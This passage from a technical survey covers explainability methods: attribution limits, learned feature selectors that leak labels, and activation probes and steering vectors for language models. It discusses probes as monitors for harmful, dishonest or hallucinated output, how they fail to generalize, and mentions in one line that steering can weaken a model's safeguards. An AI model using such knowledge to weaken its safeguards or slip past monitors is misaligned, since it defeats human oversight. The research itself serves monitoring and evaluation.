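Because this is a worst-case result, training might never produce the models on which these methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing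 on images, where the inputs were individual pixels. The methods can therefore fail on trained networks as well as on artificial functions, though single pixels are a hard case because changing one rarely affects the output much.

Some narrower questions can be answered despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. For larger changes, one can test sensitivity by running the network on many altered inputs. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, one can also calculate how many runs are enough. In their example, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested, so this works for checking a specific suspicion but not for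 searching a whole image.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* by asking how far an explanation narrows down the functions the model could be computing. Without further assumptions, knowing the gradient at one point doesn't reduce the complexity of the set of possible functions. The gradient becomes informative if the function is known to be smooth enough, or if the developer shows that the explanation also holds for nearby inputs. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

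### Features that nobody suspected

People can check for a watermark only if they think to look for one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions can reveal a spurious feature to someone who is not looking for it. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. To confirm that a network relied on the feature, they added it to images from other classes and required more than 85% of the predictions to switch to the marked class. For comparison, they trained normal networks in which fewer than 10% switched.

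When the images contained the tag, attribution maps from the networks that relied on it highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity (where 1 means identical) to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from the normal networks also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the testers knew about it.

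An analyst who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of untagged images from the two kinds of network and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. Their figures support this most clearly for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps had a similarity of 0.75 on the hand X-rays. For the other three methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps differed more. But maps from two normal networks might differ as much, and an analyst usually has only one network to examine. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare the two kinds of network and argues that some methods may be effective after all.

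Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. For networks that relied on a spurious feature, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such features. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. Only the group that had received the warning and used a method that tests for named concepts rejected it, with a median of 2.

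In a similar condition in one of the 2026 benchmarks, Katakam gave each class of small images its own misleading background. The network was right only about half the time, and every method's maps were close to random. We can't conclude from this whether maps can expose a misleading background, because testing that requires a network that has learned to use it.

Once someone suspects that a network relies on a particular feature, they can test for it directly. Adebayo and colleagues did this with their own networks by adding a tag to untagged images and counting the predictions that changed. This check is more direct than any attribution map because it measures the network's reliance on the tag itself, and it needs no gradients or baseline.

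## Training a second network to select the inputs

Attribution methods score every input feature, but an analyst still has to decide how many of the highest-scoring features to treat as important. Another approach is to train a network, called a selector, to pick a small set of features for each example. The selector reads the whole input and produces a mask, which marks each feature as visible or hidden. A predictor network then has to produce the answer using only the visible features. Training favours masks that let the predictor answer correctly and limits how many features they show.

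### Which model the selection explains

A bank could use a selector to explain the credit model it already has, or to build a new model that selects its own inputs. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four versions, which are used to answer different questions.

| Target for the predictor | Predictor fixed in advance | Predictor trained for the purpose |
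|---|---|---|
| True labels | Which inputs let this predictor find the true answer? | Which inputs does a new model need for its own predictions? |
| Existing model's outputs | Which inputs let the model repeat the answer it gives on the full input? | Which inputs let a stand-in repeat the model's answers? |

A stand-in shows which features are enough to predict the credit model's outputs. As with remove and retrain, these may include a feature that the credit model doesn't use but that duplicates one it does.

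### Learning to Explain and INVASE

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a selector and a stand-in on an existing model's outputs. Their method, L2X, fixes the number of visible features at k and looks for the selection with the highest mutual information:

maximise I(X_S ; Y), where S is the selector's choice of k features

X_S stands for the values of the chosen features and Y for the model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃, the output has four equally likely values, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing x₁ leaves two possible outputs and so provides 1 bit. Knowing x₂ or x₃ alone provides no information, but knowing both provides 1 bit. Scoring whole sets of features can therefore find such pairs.

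Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probability of each output given every possible set of k features. Chen and colleagues instead maximise the average of log Q(Y | X_S), where Q is the predictor's estimate of this probability. For a set chosen in advance, this average plus a constant never exceeds the true mutual information, and the two are equal when the predictor's estimates are exact.

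The selector's yes-or-no choice is hard to train because it has no useful gradient. A small change to a weight usually leaves the choice as it was, and occasionally flips it. L2X gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-softmax:

1. The selector gives each feature a probability.
2. The program adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability. The noise has a particular distribution, which ensures that each feature comes out on top exactly as often as its probability says.
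3. Instead of taking the top feature, the program divides the totals by a small number called the temperature, exponentiates them, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It does this k times, keeps the largest weight each feature received, and multiplies the inputs by these weights.

Without the noise, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become weights of 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001 at the temperature of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used. These weights come close to selecting only the first feature, but they still have a gradient. After training, the program takes the k features with the highest scores. This requires one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and SHAP can require thousands of runs of the original model per example.

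Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. The selector chose four of the 49 patches in each image. With the rest blanked out, the original network gave the same answer as it did for the full image 95.8% of the time.

L2X shows the same number of features for every example, even if some examples need more. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, blame this fixed number for inconsistent results across settings. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Their selector decides on each feature separately, and training maximises the average of

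log q(y | visible features) − λ · (number of visible features)

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct answer and λ sets the price of a feature. If λ is 0.1, showing one more feature pays only if it multiplies that probability by more than about 1.1.

INVASE trains with yes-or-no masks, which gradients cannot pass through, so it tries random masks and makes the successful ones more likely. A third network, which receives the full input, provides a standard for judging each mask, mainly to make training less erratic. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that INVASE's predictor learns from the true labels, and concludes that the predictor is the model being explained. But Senetaire and colleagues classify INVASE as a stand-in for an existing model. The algorithm can work either way, so a user has to find out which labels the predictor learned from.

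### How the selection can give away the answer

The predictor can use which features are visible as well as what they contain. Suppose every photograph shows a cat or a dog in the middle of a lawn, with only grass at the edges. The selector receives the whole photograph, so it can learn to identify the animal and reveal the leftmost patch for every cat and the rightmost patch for every dog. The predictor then learns to output "cat" when the left patch is visible and "dog" when the right one is. Its output is always correct, although the visible patch contains only grass and the predictor uses only the patch's position.

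The table compares this with a selection that shows the animal, assuming that recognising the animal takes four patches and that λ is 0.1. The last column gives the accuracy of someone who sees the patches but doesn't know the code.

| Visible patches | Predictor's accuracy | Average penalty | Accuracy without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four patches of the animal | 100% | 0.4 | 100% |
| Left patch for cats, right patch for dogs | 100% | 0.1 | 50% |
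| Nothing for cats, one patch for dogs | 100% | 0.05 | 50% |

The penalty is meant to make explanations concise, but here it favors the code over the real explanation. An analyst looking at the selected patches might conclude that the network relied on the background, which would also be wrong. Removing inputs and retraining, as in ROAR, would not expose the problem, because a new predictor trained on the selections would learn the same code.

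Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a case almost as extreme. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy while giving the predictor only one of 784 pixels. They also prove that, for methods that train the selector and predictor together, the best solution selects at most one feature per example if the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with every feature selected.

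The function f meets these conditions, with four outputs and four inputs. The selector could show x₁ when the output is 3, x₂ when it is 1, x₃ when it is −1 and x₄ when it is −3. Showing one input would then reveal all 2 bits of the output, and a quarter of the explanations would name x₄, which f does not use. The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to noisy labels, where each mask can stand for a different set of class probabilities. Many features provide more than enough masks for this.

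The objective causes the problem. Chen and colleagues wanted to maximise the information in the visible values, but training both networks together maximises the information in the values and the choice of inputs combined.

In a milder version, the selector hides only some of the relevant features. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. An abnormal level might make heart imaging the best guide to a patient's risk, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can show the heart images or the X-ray and leave troponin out, because the choice between them already indicates to the predictor whether troponin was abnormal. The explanation then shows only relevant features but omits the troponin result that determined which image was more useful.

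### Training the predictor on random masks

In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues stop the predictor from learning a code by training it on random masks that show each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, with a penalty on their number as before. They also train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks to score the selections of any method.

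For a fair comparison, BASE-X uses the same training procedure as REAL-X, except that its selector and predictor learn together. The table shows the results on handwritten digits, where a network that saw the whole image was 97.8% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
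| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's result is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that training the predictor separately helps, since the two methods differ in little else.

The evaluator's exact scores are less reliable. The random masks used to train it leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, and almost never fewer than 340, so it is not trained on very sparse selections. This may partly explain the INVASE result. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE's selector chose much the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that never changes cannot encode information about the input. REAL-X also has an advantage because its predictor is trained in the same way as the evaluator.

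In three artificial datasets, the sign of one input, x₁₁, determined which other inputs affected the outcome. REAL-X selected x₁₁ every time, compared with 38–47% of the time for INVASE and 24–62% for L2X, but 3–11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1–3% for INVASE. The evaluator's accuracy can stay almost the same when an important input is left out. On the first dataset, it was 68.6% with REAL-X's selections and 68.4% with L2X's, although L2X had left out x₁₁ in three quarters of cases.

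Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29. This shows only that REAL-X's selections looked medically sensible to the radiologists.

### A stricter definition of leakage

A selector can reveal the label through its choice of inputs even if the predictor has not learned a code for those choices. Suppose the label is the majority result of three coin flips, and the selector may show the predictor only one flip. A flip chosen at random matches the majority 75% of the time. A selector with access to all three can always show one that matches, so a predictor that repeats the flip it is shown will always be right. Training the predictor on random masks does not prevent this, because that training teaches it to repeat the shown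 flip.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) define leakage to cover both kinds of case. A selector leaks if, once the visible values are known, also knowing that it selected them changes the probability of the label or of the hidden values. They prove that a selector avoids leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the visible values. A single counterexample therefore shows that a selector leaks. For example, when the coins are heads, heads and tails, the selector may show the first. Changing the second to tails would make it show a different coin, so its selection depended on a hidden value.

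By this standard, they argue, REAL-X reduces the problem without solving its cause. Their alternative, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), never lets the selector see a hidden value:

1. The selector starts with everything hidden, so its first choice cannot depend on the example.
2. It sees the values it has revealed and decides whether to stop or reveal more.
3. It can never hide a feature again, and the predictor answers from whatever is visible at the end.

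In the troponin example, such a selector could reveal the troponin level first and then the appropriate scan, so the explanation would include the test that determined which scan to use. Oosterhuis and colleagues report that SUWR predicts about as well as the best existing methods while using few features. The restriction seems to be a bigger drawback for photographs in which the object can be anywhere, since the selector would have to search for it patch by patch.

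### Filling in the hidden features

Senetaire and colleagues treat the mask as an unobserved variable in a statistical model. The model's prediction is an average over possible masks, weighted by how likely the selector is to choose each one:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

In this formula, z is a mask, p(z | x) comes from the selector and p(y | x, z) comes from the predictor. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the observed labels, with a limit or penalty on the number of visible features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X fit this framework, called LEX, but differ in how they sample masks, limit the number of visible features and fill in the hidden ones.

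Senetaire and colleagues consider filling in the hidden values the critical step. The three earlier methods replace every hidden value with zero. LEX draws several plausible values for the hidden features, ideally from their distribution given the visible ones, and averages the resulting predictions. This also addresses a weakness of REAL-X, whose predictor must learn to respond to every pattern of zeros. The best response can change abruptly between patterns, which makes it hard for a network to learn.

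To test this, they placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of clothing, in random order, and trained the model to name the digit. Any visible pixel in the clothing picture counts as an error. With about 10% of pixels visible, filling the hidden pixels with sampled plausible values left fewer pixels visible in the clothing picture than filling them with zeros did, with or without REAL-X's separate training, and accuracy stayed high. But on photographs of smiling faces, sampling did no better than filling with a constant. The digit test would also miss a code that used only pixels in the digit's half of the image.

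### Removing features by degrees

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, try to keep the speed of joint training without the leakage. Their selector gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives a mixture of the real value x and a value r from a randomly chosen training example:

z = m·x + (1 − m)·r

If someone's age is 30, the random value is 70 and m is 0.8, the predictor receives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38. Because m varies smoothly, ordinary gradients can train both networks together. A penalty on the average m encourages hiding features. Its weight grows with the square of training progress, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to use fewer features. A feature counts as selected if its m is above 0.5.

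Random replacement makes it harder for the predictor to recognise a hidden feature, because a zero no longer marks it. Ellinson and colleagues prove that with fixed replacement values, a jointly trained system can leave out an input like x₁₁ at least half the time without losing accuracy. They also claim that leakage is impossible under ideal conditions, in which each feature is either kept or replaced completely and the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. The method used in practice meets neither condition, because it mixes each feature's value with its replacement and draws each replacement without regard to the other features.

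The claim seems too strong even under ideal conditions, because the proof assumes the set of visible features is fixed, while a selector chooses it based on the input. Suppose one feature is a coin flip unrelated to a cat-or-dog label, with heads standing for "cat". The selector keeps the coin when it matches the label and flips it again when it doesn't. The coin the predictor receives then matches the label 75% of the time, and the majority of 21 such coins would match it more than 99% of the time. The penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

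The experiments are more encouraging. The table covers the three tasks in which one input determines which others matter. F1 combines the share of relevant features found with the share of selected features that are relevant, and a perfect score is 100.

| Measure | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features found, 11 unrelated inputs | 97–99% | 83–90% | 88–98% |
| Deciding input found | 100% | about 51% | 100% |
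| F1, 100 inputs | 66–77 | 53–84 | 68 |
| F1, real credit records with artificial labels | 71–81 | 57–74 | 52–66 |
| Typical running time, 11 inputs | 5 seconds | 79 minutes | 76 seconds |

Hide&Seek found the deciding input even when the inputs were strongly correlated, so this form of leakage did not appear in practice. Its lead is less consistent on the harder tests. On the credit records, 28–39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. In a simpler task on the same records, where the same four inputs always mattered, it scored 67 and INVASE scored 100. The running times also reflect that INVASE had about 30 times as many weights and trained for 20 times as many passes through the data.

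### Selecting passages of text

For text, the selection is often called a rationale, a short passage that should be enough to justify the answer. An early method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), described by Senetaire and colleagues, trains a selector and a predictor together. One penalty limits the number of words selected, and another favours adjacent words. The second penalty makes the rationale easier to read because it produces phrases, but it doesn't stop the selector from encoding the answer in its choice of words. Deleting the unselected words hides their positions, but the selector could still encode the answer in the number of words it keeps.

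Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews averaged 231 words, and the selector chose ten from each. Given only those ten words, the original network classified over 90% of reviews the same way as it did with the full text. People who read the ten words agreed with the network 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% reported for people who read whole reviews. People who read a single sentence agreed 77.4% of the time.

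Neither the original network nor the human readers trained with the selector, so they could not have learned a private code with it. But the selector may still have picked only words that fit the network's answer, as in the coin example. If a review contains both "captivating" and "boring", the selector can show the first when the network's answer is positive and the second when it is negative. Readers will agree with the network either way, even if it based its answer on something else. High agreement therefore shows that the selected words suggest the answer, but not that the network relied on them.

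### Checks before trusting a selector

These checks look for different faults, and a selector can pass some and fail others.

1. **Predict the label from the mask alone.** Train a small model on the masks, with all the values removed. In the grass example it would be 100% accurate. High accuracy is a warning rather than proof, because a mask that correctly follows the strokes of a digit also shows which digit it is.
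2. **Keep the mask and swap the contents.** Fill the visible positions with values from an example of another class. If the predictions stay the same, they come from the mask.
3. **Change only hidden features.** Any change in the probability of the original selection is leakage by Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition. It helps to record how often this happens, and to use realistic replacement values.
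4. **Train an independent evaluator.** It should learn from random masks that show anything from a few features to nearly all of them, so that sparse selections are familiar. Compare its accuracy with its confidence. In the coin example it would be 75% confident and 100% correct, which reveals that the selector used hidden information.
5. **Plant a deciding feature.** Add an input that determines which others matter, retrain the whole system, and see whether the selector shows it. An evaluator's score alone could miss this omission.
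6. **Test the original model on the full input.** Replace the selected features, leave everything else in place, and compare the change in output with the effect of replacing the same number of randomly chosen features. This is the only check here that tests directly whether an existing model relies on the selection, and it needs several plausible replacement values.

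## Detecting named concepts in a language model's activations

Pixels, table columns and words are often the wrong units for questions about a language model. A company may want to know whether a chatbot's answer contains an invented fact, or whether a user's request is dangerous, and usually no single word determines this. People can phrase the same dangerous request in completely different words, and a harmless question about how to kill a frozen program uses the same verb as a threat. So even a correct list of the most influential words in one prompt is little help with the next.

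Researchers look in a language model's activations for properties of the prompt, such as whether it is a dangerous request. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. Because a layer can use information from earlier tokens, the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. If dangerous requests shift these activations in a similar way regardless of wording, a small model called a probe can learn to recognise the shift.

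### How to train a probe

1. Collect prompts and label each one according to whether it has the property.
2. Run the prompts through the language model without changing its weights, and record the activations of a chosen token at every layer.
3. At each layer, fit a predictor of the label from the activations. Logistic regression, a common choice, multiplies the activations by a list of weights, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.
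4. Choose the best layer using a second set of prompts, and measure accuracy on a third set that played no part in the fitting or the choice.

The weights of a linear probe form a direction in activation space, which researchers use as the concept vector. An even simpler method, which needs no fitting, is to take the difference between two average activations. For example, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* subtracts the average for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones.

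In the four-unit network that computes f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃, a linear probe can recover whether x₂ and x₃ agree, because h₂ + h₃ − 1 equals their product. It can recover x₄ just as well, since 2h₄ − 1 equals x₄.

The choice of prompts determines what the probe learns. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train one probe on programming questions, half of which ask for an answer in C++ and half in Python. Both halves are about programming, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, use a looser contrast. They ask the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, and half the prompts begin with an instruction to play a role, such as someone who is afraid of marriage. The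 resulting direction may partly represent being told to play a role. Giving the other half a different role would help to isolate the fear.

Labels can also limit a probe. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* used GPT-4o to label conversations as high or low stakes. Human reviewers agreed with these labels 86.7% of the time but with each other only 77.6%. When people disagree this often, a very accurate probe may mostly have learned the labelling model's judgement.

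### Concept vectors from recursive feature machines

A linear probe fails when a property depends on how activations interact. If a layer's only activations were x₂ and x₃, no linear probe could correctly determine whether they agree in more than 75% of cases. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the linear probe with a recursive feature machine (RFM), which alternates between fitting a predictor and reweighting its inputs using the average gradient outer product (AGOP).

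They fit a separate RFM to the last token's activations at each layer and use the leading eigenvectors of its AGOP as the layer's concept vectors. For each prompt, they take the dot product of each layer's activations with that layer's concept vectors, giving one number per vector. With one vector per layer, this reduces Llama-3.1-8B's 131,072 activations for the last token to 32 numbers. A second predictor then combines these numbers into a single answer.

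The second predictor can be linear or another RFM, and the choice can matter. In the example with x₂ and x₃, the AGOP of a good predictor has two equally important directions, one for each input. A linear model given x₂ and x₃ still could not compute their product.

When labels are numerical, an RFM can use information that averaging would lose. Beaglehole and colleagues trained one on product reviews rated from 1 to 5 and obtained a direction for sentiment without first dividing the reviews into good and bad.

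### How well the probes detect hallucinations

Beaglehole and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks for harmful, toxic and untruthful content, and for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's output. The table shows percentage accuracy on the four hallucination tasks, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe column uses a single method, both at each layer and to combine the layers. In HaluEval-Wild, unlike the other tasks, the probe has to sort questions that tend to cause hallucinations into six categories.

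| Task | RFM | Logistic regression | Linear regression | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 65.2 ± 0.7 |
| HaluEval, general detection | 83.7 ± 0.2 | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 65.2 ± 0.7 |
| FAVA | 68.4 ± 4.0 | 61.4 ± 4.2 | 66.1 ± 3.8 | 66.9 ± 3.1 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 64.5 ± 6.1 | 66.7 ± 5.9 | 63.7 ± 8.6 | 46.2 ± 4.9 |

The most striking result is that the RFM beat GPT-4o by almost 29 points on HaluEval. The choice of RFM explains little of this gap, because logistic regression did nearly as well. The larger difference is that the probes learned from labelled examples of the same benchmark, while GPT-4o answered from a prompt. A probe can use any regularity that separates the benchmark's true answers from its false ones, including their length or style. A probe given only the length of each answer would be a useful control.

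The table also gives GPT-4o the same accuracy and error margin on the first two tasks, and the preprint reports identical F1 scores for them. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of the two comparisons with GPT-4o is doubtful.

On FAVA, the RFM's lead over GPT-4o was 1.5 points, well within the error margins. GPT-4o had a slightly higher F1 score, which balances missed hallucinations against false alarms, at 0.660 to the RFM's 0.652. When prompted, Llama-3.1-8B was right 54.3% of the time but had an F1 score of zero, meaning it correctly identified no hallucinations. Its activations therefore contained some information that was missing from its answers.

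Beaglehole and colleagues compared eight probes on four tasks, and the best probe on every task included an RFM. But half of the eight probes included one, and the best of these beat the best purely linear probe by only 0.3, 0.6, 2.3 and 1.6 points. The last two differences are smaller than the error margins.

Combining layers sometimes made a bigger difference. In the general detection task, which reused directions learned from question answering, combining layers raised logistic regression's accuracy from 71.0% at the best single layer to 81.8%. But on HaluEval-Wild, an RFM reached 70.2% at the best single layer, almost six points higher than with combined layers.

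The results for other kinds of content were similar. With activations from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe for dishonest statements used an RFM and had an F1 score of 0.909, compared with 0.907 for linear probes and 0.899 for GPT-4o. The best probe for toxic content was purely linear and scored 0.754, while a model trained specifically for that benchmark scored 0.772. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, the RFM beat the best linear probe by more, 0.850 to 0.825.

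All of these language models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the comparison does not show that probes would outperform a current model prompted to check for hallucinations. It also gives no direct evidence of how well probes work on the activations of current models.

### The published paper and later tests

*Science* published the paper in February 2026 under the title *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. By then the work covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, experts, personas and people who love a particular place. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of a training set with 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. Patringenaru (2026) reports in *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* that finding a concept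 took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. The team worked with open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and could not test closed ones such as Claude.

Hsu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the *Science* paper, measured how well single RFM directions detect concepts in four language models. For each of 11 tasks, they projected the last token's activations onto the direction at each layer and fitted a linear model to the resulting number. Averaged across layers, these linear models were right 93–97% of the time with RFM directions, compared with 66–68% with random directions and about 50% for guessing.

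This supports the claim that RFM directions carry information about the concepts. The comparison did not include an ordinary linear probe, so it doesn't show that RFM directions carry more information than a probe's direction would. Hsu and colleagues also tested directions from LoRA and ReFT, two methods that adapt a model by training a small number of parameters, and these averaged only 68–74%. But RFM had been trained to separate examples with and without the concept, while LoRA and ReFT had been trained on ten examples to produce a certain kind of output.

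At the best layer for each task, the random directions detected the concept 85–96% of the time. Choosing the best of many layers favours lucky results, but luck alone is unlikely to explain scores this high. A difference between two sets of prompts can shift activations in so many directions that even a random one detects it. High accuracy at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a special direction for the concept.

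A probe also has to work on text unlike its training examples. The 2025 paper *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found that hallucination probes do not, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use one outside the benchmark that supplied its labels. The high-stakes study tested generalization more rigorously than most benchmarks do, by training probes on synthetic conversations and testing them on substantially different datasets. It also found that the way a probe combines tokens matters. The three best methods included averaging the activations over all tokens and a version that learns which tokens should count most.

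More complex probes can be useful for reasons other than accuracy. *Beyond Linear Probes* adds polynomial terms to a linear probe in stages, so a monitor can stop early on easy prompts and do more computation on difficult ones.

### Whether the model uses what it encodes

A probe for "dangerous request" could be perfectly accurate even if what it detects has no effect on the model's answer, like x₄ in the four-unit network. To study how often networks encode features without using them, researchers have trained networks on artificial data for which the researchers know exactly which features the task requires.

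In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen used a dataset in which each image had a shape, a texture and a colour. They trained image networks to identify one of these properties, then tried to recover all three from the activations with linear probes. Training made the property that the task required easier to recover and the others harder, but some information about the others could remain. Some of that information was already there before training, because random weights do not erase everything in an image.

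In experiments where two features predicted the label equally well, networks mainly represented one of them, usually the one that a linear probe could recover more easily from the untrained network. An easy feature could even suppress a harder one that predicted the label better. A probe can therefore show which feature training favored, but only if the analyst compares its accuracy with the same probe's accuracy on the untrained network.

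This comparison still doesn't measure how much each feature contributes to the output. To address this, Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Hermann trained networks to report several features of each input and tried to give every feature the same role in the task (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). For example, one feature might follow a simple linear rule and another require a nonlinear combination of inputs. The networks learned to report both accurately.

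Even so, the simpler feature accounted for much more of the variation in the activations. Networks also tended to represent features they learned earlier more strongly than those they learned later. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the order in which the network output the features also affected how strongly it represented them. The strength of a feature's representation is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the network depends on it.

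The four-unit network shows how a feature can account for much of the variation in a layer without affecting the output. Multiplying the weight into h₄ by 100 would make h₄ account for almost all the variation in the hidden layer, but the output would still not depend on it. An analyst who kept only the directions with the most variation would keep x₄ and discard everything that affects the output. The features in the 2024 experiments all affected the output, so the bias there was less extreme, but it could still lead an analyst to overlook a complex feature that the output depends on.

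These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, so they don't show how often a language model encodes a concept without using it. They do show that a network doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can recover, and that the most strongly represented features aren't necessarily the most important.

### Changing activations along a concept vector

One way to test for an effect is to change the activations and observe the output. Researchers usually do this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the concept vector c to a layer's activations h while the model generates text:

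h′ = h + ε·c

A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Beaglehole and colleagues derived a vector from prompts about two people named Newton, the physicist and an American football player. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B about the football player's accomplishments and steered it towards the physicist, it described a mathematician who wrote the *Principia*. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards.

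Steering is evidence that the direction can affect the answer under the tested conditions, but it doesn't establish that the model uses this direction to decide which Newton a question is about.

To see why, suppose the four-unit network had a fifth unit, h₅ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5), which added its value to the output. When each input is +1 or −1, the sum in brackets is never above −3, so h₅ is always zero. Adding 2 to h₅ would still raise the output by 2, so steering can succeed through a unit that never contributes to the network's output on the dataset.

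Hsu and colleagues found a similar result in language models. They steered with several kinds of direction, first at a fixed strength ε and then at one that varied with the context. For the second method, they trained an additional vector at each layer to set ε based on the current activations, using only ten examples per task. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across the 11 tasks and four models.

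| Direction | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66 | 79 |
| Logistic regression | 68 | 76 |
| Difference between averages | 67 | 76 |
| Random | 29 | 62 |
| One arbitrary neuron per layer | 25 | 61 |

At a fixed strength, the learned directions did far better than random ones. This is good evidence that probes find directions with a particular connection to the output. Logistic regression did slightly better than the RFM on all four models.

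With a learned strength, however, random directions worked almost as well as RFM directions do at a fixed strength. On six of the tasks, including translation and step-by-step reasoning, random directions or single neurons were competitive with RFM directions even when all of them used a learned strength. A random direction has no special connection to translation, so its success must come largely from learning when and how strongly to steer. Later layers can turn a well-timed change in an arbitrary direction into the desired output. Researchers who claim that a steering experiment reveals how a model represents a concept should therefore show that equally tuned random directions fail.

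Failure to steer is also hard to interpret, because it can depend on which token supplies the activations for the RFM. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the 512-concept test on Llama-3.1-8B and changed only this token. Each prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply and include a label for its turn. Steering succeeded for 49.3% of the concepts when they used the token that closes the label, as the original work had, and for 61.3% when they used the token that opens it.

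The difference was much larger for particular classes. For fears, the success rate was 10.3% with the closing marker and 74.5% with the opening marker. For moods, the closing marker did better, at 99.0% compared with 72.5%. Choosing the token separately at each layer, based on how strongly it attended to the instruction that introduced the concept, raised the overall rate to 78.2%, and further changes brought it to about 95%. Someone who tried only the closing marker could have concluded that the model had no usable representation of most fears.

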